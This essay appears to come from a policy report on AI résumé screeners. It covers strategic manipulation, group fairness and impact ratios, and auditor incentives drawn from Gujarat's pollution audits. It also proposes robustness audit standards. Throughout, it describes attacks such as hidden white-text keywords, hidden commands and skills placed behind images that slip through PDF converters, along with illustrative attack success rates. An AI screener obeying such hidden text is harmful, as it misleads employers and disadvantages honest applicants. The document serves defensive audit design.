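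The rule-setter wants f(Δ(x)) to match the correct decision on the applicant's real features as often as possible. Suppose résumés are scored from 0 to 100, people with an honest score of 50 or more are qualified, and applicants find it worthwhile to pad their résumés by up to 20 points. If the employer sets the cutoff at 50, everyone with an honest score of 30 or more will pass. If the employer anticipates the padding and sets the cutoff at 70, only people with an honest score of 50 or more will pass, so every decision is correct even though many of the résumés are padded.

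Hardt and colleagues prove that a rule-setter can get arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy if the cost of changing features is "separable", which roughly means that it equals a value set by the new features minus a value set by the old ones. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that, under this assumption, at least one of any two sets of features can be changed into the other at no cost. This seems wrong for a nurse's résumé and a software engineer's, since changing either into the other would have some cost. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that, without such an assumption, finding the best rule is computationally intractable in general.

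Job applicants also rarely know the exact rule. But Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is unreliable, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) describes self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to swap tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

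### Groups with different costs

With a bar of 70, the employer in the example makes no mistakes, but a qualified applicant with an honest score of 55 has to pad it by 15 points to be accepted. Milli and colleagues define the social burden as the average cost that qualified people must bear to be accepted. They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, any rule that is more accurate than one that ignores manipulation also increases this burden.

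Suppose the honest scores of qualified applicants are spread evenly from 50 to 100. With a bar of 60, a fifth of these applicants have to pad their scores by an average of five points, so the social burden is one point per qualified applicant. With a bar of 70, two fifths have to pad their scores by an average of ten points, and the burden is four points.

Now suppose that padding costs a second group κ times as much, perhaps because its members can't afford the best chatbot or don't know any recruiters. If qualified people in both groups have the same spread of honest scores, the gap between the groups' burdens is:

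gap = (κ − 1) × the first group's burden

If padding takes the second group twice as much effort, the gap equals the first group's burden, so raising the bar from 60 to 70 makes the gap four times as large.

A gap can also appear when adapting is equally hard for both groups. Milli and colleagues give the example of a tool that penalises grammatical errors in job applications. Careless applicants make more errors, but so do careful non-native speakers, so qualified non-native speakers start further below the threshold. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. A stricter threshold would therefore burden creditworthy Black borrowers more, although the researchers had to assume how hard it is to raise a score.

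*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan, 2018) examines which applicants get the wrong decision, assuming that the rule-setter must use the same rule for both groups. In the table, honest scores in both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and anyone with 50 or more is qualified. The first group can add up to 20 points. The second group finds it twice as hard to add points, so it can add only up to 10.

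| Bar | First group selected | Second group selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | 60% | 0.86 |
| 60 | 60% | 50% | 0.83 |
| 65 | 55% | 45% | 0.82 |
| 70 | 50% | 40% | 0.80 |

If nobody padded, a bar of 50 would select half of each group and the impact ratio would be 1. With padding, the only errors at a bar of 60 are wrongful admissions of a tenth of the first group, and the only errors at a bar of 70 are wrongful rejections of a tenth of the second. Any bar in between produces some of both errors. Hu and colleagues prove that, in their model, a rule-setter who minimises mistakes always errs only in favour of the group with lower costs and against the group with higher costs.

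If the groups are the same size, the employer makes the same number of mistakes at every bar from 60 to 70. It might choose 70 because it would rather miss good candidates than interview bad ones. That would be a reasonable way to resist manipulation, but it would also lower the impact ratio to the four-fifths threshold.

Helping the disadvantaged group to compete does not always work. Hu and colleagues find cases in which the rule-setter subsidises that group's manipulation costs and both groups end up worse off. For instance, an employer that offered free help with résumés might raise its hiring standard so far that applicants lost more than they gained. The researchers show only that such cases exist, not that most help would backfire.

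Equal selection rates don't guarantee equal burdens either. Suppose a tool advances half of each group, but the rejected members of one group missed the cutoff by five points on average and those of the other by 20. The impact ratio is 1, yet rejected members of the second group would have to raise their scores much more to pass. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) makes this point about fairness measures based on selection rates and shows that a different cutoff for each group could narrow the gap. But *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (2021) points out that using group membership to make decisions may be legally difficult.

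### Scoring a rewritten résumé as well

Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two Tickets are Better than One*, propose a way to reduce the advantage that better chatbots give some job applicants, without asking who used one. They had several language models improve technology-sector résumés and scored the results with open-source screening software. For a product manager job, unqualified people's résumés improved by the best models scored about as high as qualified people's unedited ones. Rewriting a résumé a second time changed little.

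In their "two-ticket" scheme, the employer therefore runs each submitted résumé through a good model of its own, scores both versions and keeps the higher score. Take someone whose original résumé misses the bar. Suppose that a paid chatbot would give them a 60% chance of passing and a free one a 20% chance, a gap of 40 percentage points. If the employer's rewrite would pass half the time, independently of the applicant's, the chances become:

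- with the paid chatbot, 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 80%
- with the free chatbot, 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 60%

The gap halves to 20 points. Cohen and colleagues prove that the scheme never widens this gap as long as the employer can keep the same bar. They assume that the employer wants to accept as many qualified people as possible without accepting any unqualified ones. Such an employer can keep its bar if its model is no better than the best one applicants use, since a better model might help unqualified people clear the bar.

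They also prove that the gap shrinks towards zero if the employer repeats the rewriting many times, provided its model is at least as good as the applicants' best. The employer can satisfy both conditions by using the same model as the best-equipped applicants, as the researchers did in their experiment.

The experiment used 520 résumés from designers and project managers. Half the applicants could use GPT-4o. When the other half had no chatbot, the scheme raised the share of qualified people accepted for the design job from 22% to 38% and cut the gap between the groups from 27 percentage points to one. For the project manager job, the share rose only from 11% to 14%, and the gap fell from ten points to five. When the other half could use GPT-4o mini, which was free at the time, the gap was small to begin with and the scheme barely changed it.

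The scheme makes access to chatbots fairer but does not make the tool harder to trick. The theory assumes that chatbots change a résumé's style and leave the facts alone. If an applicant hides a list of false skills in the résumé, the employer still keeps the higher of the two scores, so the applicant loses nothing. The guarantee may also fail when an employer has a fixed number of interviews, because the employer would have to raise the passing score if more people passed.

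### How manipulation changes an impact ratio

Suppose two groups of 500 people apply to an employer with unlimited places. The tool advances 250 people from the first group and 225 from the second, so the selection rates are 50% and 45% and the impact ratio is 0.90. The table shows what happens if some of the people the tool would have rejected manipulate it successfully.

| Successful manipulation | First group advanced | Second group advanced | Impact ratio | Advanced by manipulation |
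|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 225 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 20% of those rejected in each group | 300 | 280 | 0.93 | 105 |
| 20% in the first group, 4% in the second | 300 | 236 | 0.79 | 61 |

When both groups manipulate at the same rate, the tool looks slightly fairer, although 105 of the 580 people it advances got through by manipulation. The ratio rises because the second group had more rejected people to begin with. If every rejected applicant manipulated successfully, the tool would advance everyone, so the ratio would be 1 and the tool would be useless.

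In the last row, fewer people get through by manipulation, but the ratio falls below four-fifths. If 20% of the first group's rejected applicants get through this way, about 5.5% of the second group's would have to do the same to keep the ratio at 0.80.

Hidden text alone would probably not have such a large effect at the rates researchers have measured. Polishing a résumé with a chatbot is much more common. Cohen and colleagues cite a survey in which 57% of respondents admitted using AI to create theirs. Unequal access to good chatbots is therefore more likely than hidden text to cause a large shift in the ratio, but nobody has measured the effect on a commercial tool.

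The figures change if the employer has only 475 places, the number it would have filled without manipulation. Suppose manipulators take the top places and honest applicants in both groups lose places in proportion to their numbers. The ratio is then 0.94 in the equal case, where 105 honest applicants lose their places, and 0.77 in the unequal case, where 61 do.

But if everyone in both groups padded their résumé by the same number of points, the ranking would be the same as if no one had, and the ratio would return to 0.90. Similarly, in experiments by Baxi and colleagues, manipulation stopped helping once most candidates did it.

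Auditors therefore can't tell how robust a tool is from its impact ratio alone. A tool with a ratio of 0.93 might be impossible to fool, or a fifth of rejected applicants might be able to fool it.

Weak robustness can also make a fairness result outdated. An auditor might correctly measure a ratio of 0.90 in January. If a trick for gaming the tool then spread on a forum read mostly by members of the first group, the ratio could fall to 0.79 by June, even though the tool and the honest applicants had not changed. New York City would still accept the January audit until the following year.

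Researchers have started to include adaptation in the definition of fairness. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) calculates each group's error rate after people have responded to the rule, then looks for the rule with the lowest error rate for the worse-off group. To calculate these error rates for a hiring tool, an auditor would need to know how easily each group can manipulate the tool, which ordinary hiring records don't show.

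### When the audited company is the strategic party

A company that wants to pass an audit may also act strategically. Several recent theorems establish how much unfairness a limited audit could miss if the company acted in bad faith. They mostly use the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between two groups' selection rates, rather than the ratio of those rates.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider an auditor with black-box access, who can only submit cases and see the tool's decisions. If the model is flexible enough to fit any pattern in the data, the auditor can't infer anything about its other decisions from the ones they see. Before the audit, the gap between the groups could be anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2. Seeing the decisions on 10% of each group narrows that range only to 1.8, or 2 −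 (0.1 + 0.1). They prove that no method of choosing the cases can beat random sampling against such a model.

Most models are less flexible than that, and the researchers found that simple ones left far less room for hidden unfairness. On the two larger of their three datasets, an auditor who checked 10% of the cases could estimate the gap quite closely for linear models. Models based on decision trees were often much harder to audit.

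Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how the possible increase in the gap depends on the size of the audit. Against a company with no limit on the models it can use, the increase is at least:

(N − B) / s

B is the number of cases the auditor checks, s is the size of the larger group, and N is the number of people for whom the opposite decision would widen the gap. In the example with two groups of 500, N is 475, made up of the 250 people rejected from the first group and the 225 selected from the second. An auditor who checked 100 cases could miss an increase of (475 − 100) / 500 = 0.75, even after choosing the best cases to check. Checking 400 would reduce this to 0.15. The auditor would have to check all 475 to rule out any increase.

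These are worst cases. When Verma and colleagues tested real models, the increases were consistently smaller than the formula gives. With a simple model on a dataset of criminal defendants, very little unfairness could remain hidden once the auditor checked more than about 50 cases. Larger audits generally reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

The theorems apply less directly to an audit based on historical records. If an employer supplies genuine records of every decision in a year, the auditor has seen all of that year's decisions. But the auditor depends on the records being complete, and most of the audits posted in New York City were missing data on some applicants' race or sex. The records also can't show how the tool will behave after the audit.

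Auditors can miss less if they obtain better data. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies auditors who check a tool's answers against cases whose right answers they already know. It proves that this can help if the company doesn't know which cases the auditor has, but doesn't protect against a determined company if the data is public.

Private data isn't a complete solution. In experiments on employment data and photographs, gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points could go undetected. Increasing the audit from 100 cases to 5,000 eliminated the undetectable gap in only one of four settings, recognising whether a person in a photograph is smiling. Honest models make few mistakes on that task, so unusual answers are easier to notice.

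Résumé screening is probably closer to the harder settings. In the study by Mu and colleagues, people with hiring experience agreed only slightly more than chance about which candidates were suitable, so a strange answer from a tool might go unnoticed. The résumé pairs that Castleman and colleagues generate should work better because the right answer is known, and an auditor can make new pairs that the vendor has never seen.

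More access would help too. Godinot and colleagues argue that regulators should get more than black-box access. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes typical audits that rely only on a provider's answers as potentially "highly brittle". Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention cryptographic methods for verifying that a company's answers are genuine, but these need the company's cooperation and are not yet widely used. Verma and colleagues suggest repeating audits, monitoring the tool in use and drawing on several independent sources of information. Even auditors who are independent of the company need such measures, because the theorems already assume an honest auditor.

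All these results concern differences between groups. Godinot and colleagues say the equivalent problem is unsolved for less common measures, which would presumably include the attack success rate of a hiring tool.

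## How an audit standard could add evidence of robustness

When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be dishonest, and a robustness standard would be worthless if testers reported whatever vendors wanted. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured this problem among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat and tested a remedy. Regulators of hiring tools could copy much of that remedy.

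### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator. On paper the system had strong safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to audit.

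Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements. When independent engineers remeasured particulate matter (dust and soot), 59% of their readings were above the legal limit, compared with only 7% of the auditors' readings. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, while 19% of the engineers' did.

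The trial covered 473 plants and changed four things for about half of them:

- researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random
- the auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, and nothing from the plant
- engineers rechecked a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning
- in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

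Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of action by the regulator, cut their emissions. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules. The earlier false reports therefore had more to do with how auditors were paid than with who the auditors were.

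The new rules did not make the audits fully reliable. In the reformed group, 39% of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just under the limit, against 14% of the engineers'. Roughly 30% of plants in each group filed no audit. Because the plants got all the changes together, Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of each. They also caution that the findings may not apply to other sectors.

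Clients choose and pay New York City's bias auditors, much as industrial plants in Gujarat once chose and paid their pollution auditors. A regulator could instead draw testers at random from an approved list, pay them from a fund that vendors finance, and have another team repeat a fifth of the tests. Rechecking should be easier for a résumé screener than for a plant's emissions, which change between visits, because a second tester can run the same file through the same version of the tool.

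Paying testers for accuracy would need more care, because a bonus for every weakness found would encourage them to pad their reports with trivial ones. It would be better to reduce the first team's bonus according to what it missed and the second team found.

### How attack tests become formalities

Tests that imitate attackers can also become a formality. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) surveyed the AI industry's red-teaming exercises and the research on them. The exercises often had a vague purpose and varied widely in what they tested, what resources the testers had and how the results were used. Feffer and colleagues think red teaming can be valuable, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

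Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes how an assessment could mislead customers even if the assessor fulfilled the contract. A developer hires a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and writes a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but the scenario is realistic. In hiring, the scope might cover the language model but leave out the PDF converter, where hidden text gets in.

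The choice of attacks matters as much as the scope. Researchers have repeatedly found that defences look much stronger against fixed sets of attacks than in adaptive tests, where the tester changes the attack in response to the defences.

It is less clear who should run the tests. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, distinguish audits in which the auditor tests the system from audits in which the company tests it and the auditor checks the evidence. They work with BABL AI, which audits hiring tools under New York City's law, and their framework uses the second approach. This approach is more efficient for companies that already have internal audit teams, and they argue that auditors who run the tests may lack the distance to judge them. They accept that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping.

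Direct testing seems safer for robustness. If the vendor chooses the attacks, an auditor can confirm that the vendor ran them properly but may never learn which ones it left out. Having a second team repeat some of the tests would address most of the worry about distance. Somebody might then have to check the second team, a problem Lam and colleagues discuss as the "regress of mistrust". In Gujarat, the engineers who did the rechecking came from colleges that never audited plants of this type, so they had no clients among the plants to please. Teams that recheck hiring audits could work under the same restriction.

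### Four ways to write the requirement

A regulator could set a fixed threshold, such as an attack success rate below 5% on a published set of 200 doctored résumés. This would be cheap, and applicants could compare vendors. But a vendor could pass with a filter that recognised those 200 files, or one that removed pure white text but let through very pale grey. A sharp limit also gives vendors and auditors a reason to report 4.9%, just as Gujarat's auditors reported readings just under the limit there.

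A process standard would require the vendor to list the threats, choose defences and keep records of its tests. This suits laws that cover many kinds of product, and the draft European standard prEN 18282 partly takes this approach. A vendor could comply by holding a yearly meeting about hidden text and recording in the minutes that the risk is low.

In an expert attack exercise, skilled testers try to fool the tool in any way the threat model allows, including ways nobody has listed. A vendor that wanted a clean result could give the testers only two days, hide the tool's scores from them and exclude the converter, and the report would still be truthful in stating that experts had found nothing.

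A regulator could also ask for a structured argument, often called an assurance case. The vendor makes a claim, for example that hidden text does not help anyone get an interview. It then divides the claim into smaller ones about the converter, the model and the passing score, and attaches evidence to each. Writing this down can expose gaps, since a vendor might notice that it has evidence about white text but none about text behind an image. But a vendor can also start from the conclusion it wants and write 200 pages to support it, for a reviewer who knows the product far less well than the vendor does.

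The attack exercise seems the best foundation because it is the only one of these options in which finding something unexpected counts as success. A one-page argument could accompany it to show what the testers left out, and a few standard metrics would make results easier to compare.

### A robustness report for a résumé screener

The entries below are for an imaginary vendor, and the numbers of hours, days and files are illustrative. But a report that omitted any of the rows would be much easier to fake.

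| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Version 4.2, including its PDF converter, instructions, language model and reasoning setting |
| Threat model | An applicant who has read the job advertisement, controls the PDF and can apply up to 20 times |
| Tester's time and access | Two testers, 80 hours in total, who saw the scores and the extracted text and knew the defences |
| Tests | 900 doctored résumés, a third of them new and withheld from the vendor |
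| Attack success rates | For each kind of manipulation, with a 95% interval |
| Honest applicants wrongly flagged | For each demographic group |
| Impact ratios | As recorded, and recalculated for stated levels of manipulation |
| Retest | After any change to the version, and at least every three months |
| Consequences | Repair within 60 days, followed by a test with new attacks |

An audit has to record the model's settings along with its version, because hidden keywords worked far more often on GPT-5 mini when Mu and colleagues lowered its reasoning setting.

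The testers' hours matter for the same reason as the audit fee in Gujarat. A reader who knows that the testers had 80 hours can judge how much a clean result means. The testers' access matters too. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum, and a tester can find some weaknesses by submitting files and seeing who advances. But suppose the passing score is 70 and a trick raises a résumé from 40 to 68. A tester who sees only decisions will record a failed attack, although the same trick would get a résumé with a slightly higher starting score past the cutoff. A tester who sees scores would notice the increase, and one who sees the extracted text can also tell immediately whether the hidden words reached the model.

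### What the success rates can show

Suppose that the testers start with résumés that the tool consistently rejects, add one kind of manipulation to each, and count how many advance.

| Manipulation | Résumés | Advanced | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills in white text | 300 | 0 | 0% | Up to about 1% |
| Hidden command | 300 | 6 | 2% | 1% to 4% |
| Skills behind an image | 300 | 48 | 16% | 12% to 21% |

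As with fake fingerprints, the summary should give the rate for the most successful manipulation, 16%, instead of the overall rate of 6%.

White text may still work occasionally, despite the zero in the first row. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as about 3/300, or 1%. This limit assumes 300 different résumés. If the tester had made ten versions each of 30 résumés, and the tool treated all ten versions of a résumé alike, there would be only 30 independent results, and the true rate could be as high as about 10%. The limit also applies only to the kinds of white text the tester tried.

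A low rate per attempt can still mean a high rate per applicant. If a trick works 5% of the time and someone makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The attempts could be 20 different tricks in applications to one employer, or the same trick sent to 20 employers. In the second case, the attempts may not be independent, because if all 20 employers use the same tool with the same settings, the trick might work with all of them or none. Then the applicant's chance of at least one success stays at 5%, but an applicant who succeeds with one employer succeeds with all 20. The average number of successes is one whether or not the attempts are independent. The report should therefore give the rate per attempt and say how many attempts the threat model allows, without assuming that they are independent.

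Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption and whoever wants to overturn it must supply the evidence. The choice of presumption makes a large difference. Suppose a standard requires that attacks succeed less than 5% of the time and presumes that tools comply. With only 20 trials, four attacks would have to succeed to overturn the presumption at the usual 5% significance level. Three successes, an observed rate of 15%, would not be enough, so a vendor would do best to pay for as few trials as possible.

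If the standard presumed instead that tools fail, the vendor would need at least 59 trials without a successful attack, so it could no longer benefit from running a small test. This seems the better rule when the vendor controls how much testing is done, though it would be harsh on a vendor whose tool failed once in 59 trials by bad luck. That vendor should be able to pay for more trials, as long as it reports all of them.

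### Honest applicants and impact ratios

The report also has to show how the defences affect honest applicants, because some of their files contain text that isn't visible on the page. A scanned résumé may carry an invisible layer of recognised text, and a PDF made for screen readers can contain descriptions of its images. A detector that compares the extracted text with the visible page might flag these files, which could disadvantage blind applicants in particular. New York City's impact ratios cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so they would not reveal that disadvantage.

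The samples have to be fairly large. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest résumés from one group and 3% from another, testing 100 from each would produce about one false alarm in the first group and three in the second, a difference that could easily arise by chance. With 1,000 from each, the expected numbers are 10 and 30, a difference much less likely to arise by chance.

The auditor can then combine the attack success rate with ordinary hiring records. Suppose again that a tool advances 250 of 500 applicants from one group and 225 of 500 from another, so the impact ratio is 0.90. If half of the first group's 250 rejected applicants put skills behind an image, and this works 16% of the time, 20 more of them advance. If nobody in the second group does it, the ratio falls to 225/270, or 0.83.

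Nobody knows how many applicants would use the trick, but the auditor can calculate how many would have to use it for the ratio to drop below 0.8. With unlimited places, that happens once about 31 more people from the first group advance. The trick works 16% of the time on the first tool, so about 195 people would have to use it, or 78% of the group's rejected applicants. It works 80% of the time on the second tool, so about 39 people, or 16%, would be enough, and a busy forum thread might reach that many.

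### Withheld tests, repairs and penalties

Vendors will learn from any test files they see, and the tests are partly meant to help them do so. But vendors may fix only those examples and leave the underlying weakness. Testers can detect this with tests the vendor hasn't seen. If a tool blocks 99% of the attacks the vendor has seen but only 85% of new ones of the same kind, the 99% figure is a poor guide to how often applicants will get past the tool. After each round, the testers can release the old files to the vendor and write new ones.

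A report with no consequences would probably change little, like the ratios published in New York City. Gujarat's plants cut their emissions because the regulator punished bad readings, in some cases by disconnecting a plant's electricity. But if a vendor were fined each time testers fooled its system, it would look for testers who found no way to fool it.

A duty to repair seems a reasonable compromise. The vendor would have 60 days to fix any weakness that let an attack succeed more than, say, 5% of the time. It would have to warn its customers in the meantime and pass a test with new attacks afterwards. Banks already have to plan repairs when testers break into their systems. The heaviest penalties would be for missing the deadline, hiding results or submitting a different version from the one on sale. Testers would be assigned at random so that vendors couldn't choose lenient ones.

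### Small employers and shared tools

A shop that hires five people a year can't pay for 80 hours of expert testing, and it shouldn't have to, because it almost certainly bought its screener from a vendor that sells the same one to others. Bommasani and colleagues analysed pymetrics data from 156 employers and 1,746 positions, and they note that over 60% of the Fortune 100 used HireVue's algorithms as of May 2023. If a thorough yearly test cost $60,000, a vendor with 156 customers could recover the money by charging each about $385.

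Testing at the vendor works best for components that all its customers share, such as the PDF converter and the defences against hidden text. Other components vary by customer. Pymetrics, for example, trained its models on each employer's own staff, though 42 of the models screened applicants at more than one company. A résumé vendor's customers will have different job descriptions and passing scores, so the testers should draw a random sample of real configurations instead of accepting a demonstration version.

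An employer would still have to calculate impact ratios for its own jobs, because a vendor's pooled data can hide disparities. Black applicants' impact ratio was 0.90 across all the pymetrics data, but about 11% of the positions with enough data showed adverse impact against them. The employer could take the attack success rates from the vendor's report and combine them with its own impact ratios using simple arithmetic.

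Desai warns that an expensive process could exclude smaller developers. A regulator could let them use a cheaper, published test set for the first year or two, though the results would be weaker evidence of robustness.

### Helping applicants cheat

A public report listing which tricks work would be a guide to tricking the tool. Lam and colleagues want audit results to be public "at least in some restricted form", which allows for the vendor's security concerns. A robustness report could have three levels of disclosure. The public would see the version, the date, the tester's name and hours, the highest success rate and the figures by group. Customers would also learn which kinds of manipulation worked and which settings were vulnerable. Only the vendor, the regulator and the rechecking team would have the files. The details of a weakness could become public once the vendor had fixed it and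 its customers had updated.

This does not remove the problem, because anyone who sees a published success rate of 40% learns that some attack works. The figure would probably also frighten the vendor's customers, who could then press for a repair. Applicants hid keywords for years without help from auditors, so secrecy would not have prevented much.

### How quickly a report goes out of date

A robustness result can become obsolete in a day if someone finds a new attack or the vendor replaces the model. Suppose a vendor replaces its model every three months and the test is yearly. If the test takes place just after a replacement, the report will cover the model in use for only a quarter of the year.

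Retests should be fairly cheap because most of the testers' time goes into finding tricks. After every update, the vendor could resubmit the saved files and the rechecking team could repeat a sample. The vendor could pay for searches for new tricks less often. Desai describes a commercial scheme for AI agents that already includes quarterly retesting.

Impact ratios go out of date for some of the same reasons as robustness results, since a new version of a model can favour different groups. Both fairness and robustness audits would improve if their results expired when the model version changed.

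### The civil rights objection

Civil rights advocates could object that bias audits exist because hiring tools may discriminate, and that robustness is mostly the employer's problem. A vendor might publicise a good robustness score to distract from a poor impact ratio. Regulators and auditors would also have to divide their time between fairness and robustness.

The people these laws protect already have too little evidence. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for an applicant to prove that a less discriminatory alternative existed, which is the last step of a disparate impact case. The applicant would train as few as seven small models, measure how accuracy trades off against the gap between groups, and extrapolate to a model of the contested size. The proof would otherwise seem to require building a rival to the vendor's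 model without the vendor's data or computing power. Cen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, and the applicant would still need a sample of the vendor's training data. An advocate could reasonably want any new money to go toward making tools like this usable.

A robustness report could occasionally help such an applicant. Suppose that manipulation is lowering the impact ratio, and the vendor's retest shows that version 4.3 blocks the manipulation, ranks honest applicants as well as version 4.2 does and has a better ratio. An employer that kept using version 4.2 would have refused an existing alternative, and the applicant would not have had to build one. The report would help only if one group used the manipulation more than another, which will often not be the case.

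The fairness figures by group would also protect against defences that exclude honest applicants from some groups more often than others, and a standard could state that no robustness result excuses a low impact ratio. But neither measure would add inspectors. New York City's agency already struggles to enforce its law, and giving it a second, more technical report to check could easily make enforcement worse. The case for adding robustness is therefore much stronger where vendors' fees would pay for the extra work, or where a different body with security expertise would do it.

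### Documents that could carry the requirement

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary. It recommends that organisations evaluate and document the fairness, security and resilience of their systems, so a robustness report would fit without changing its text. It doesn't specify attacks, success rates or a pass mark. NIST's taxonomy of attacks supplies most of the vocabulary for a threat model. An employer could require the use of both documents in a contract, and a state could refer to them in a law, as Colorado did with the framework in 2024.

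The commercial scheme that Desai mentions pairs SOC 2, an established type of report on a service company's controls, with AIUC-1, a certificate that involves technical tests of AI agents. Companies choose to buy it, probably because their customers ask for it. A vendor whose screener works as an agent could add doctored résumés to those tests. In the EU, prEN 18282 would be the natural place for the report because it is meant for providers of high-risk systems such as hiring tools, but it is still a draft.

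New York City's law, which covers employers and employment agencies, has an open-ended definition of a bias audit that might already permit part of the report. False alarms by group and impact ratios under manipulation both concern bias, so the agency could argue that it has the power to require them by rule. An attack success rate on its own would be harder to defend as part of a bias audit and would probably need a new law. The agency has not announced plans for either.

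The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has limited relevance here. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable ones, and creates no new legal requirements. The six signatories agreed to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The controls cover risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. A company that only sells résumé screeners built on one of these models has made no commitments under the accord.

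The Accord has not produced standards for auditors either. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire their outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. Those standards apply to the controls rather than the auditors, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Desai points out that the Accord does not specify who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

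Such definitions might still come. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the head of the task force may let the industry create its own safety and security standards body. If that body wrote good rules on testers' qualifications and independence, regulators of hiring could adopt them. The regulators would need to add the random assignment and rechecking themselves, since an industry body is unlikely to require either voluntarily.

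An employer can start without any of these documents. Before signing a contract, it can ask the vendor which version was tested, how many hours the testers spent and what their highest success rate was. It can then submit a few doctored résumés of its own to check whether the vendor's answers are plausible.
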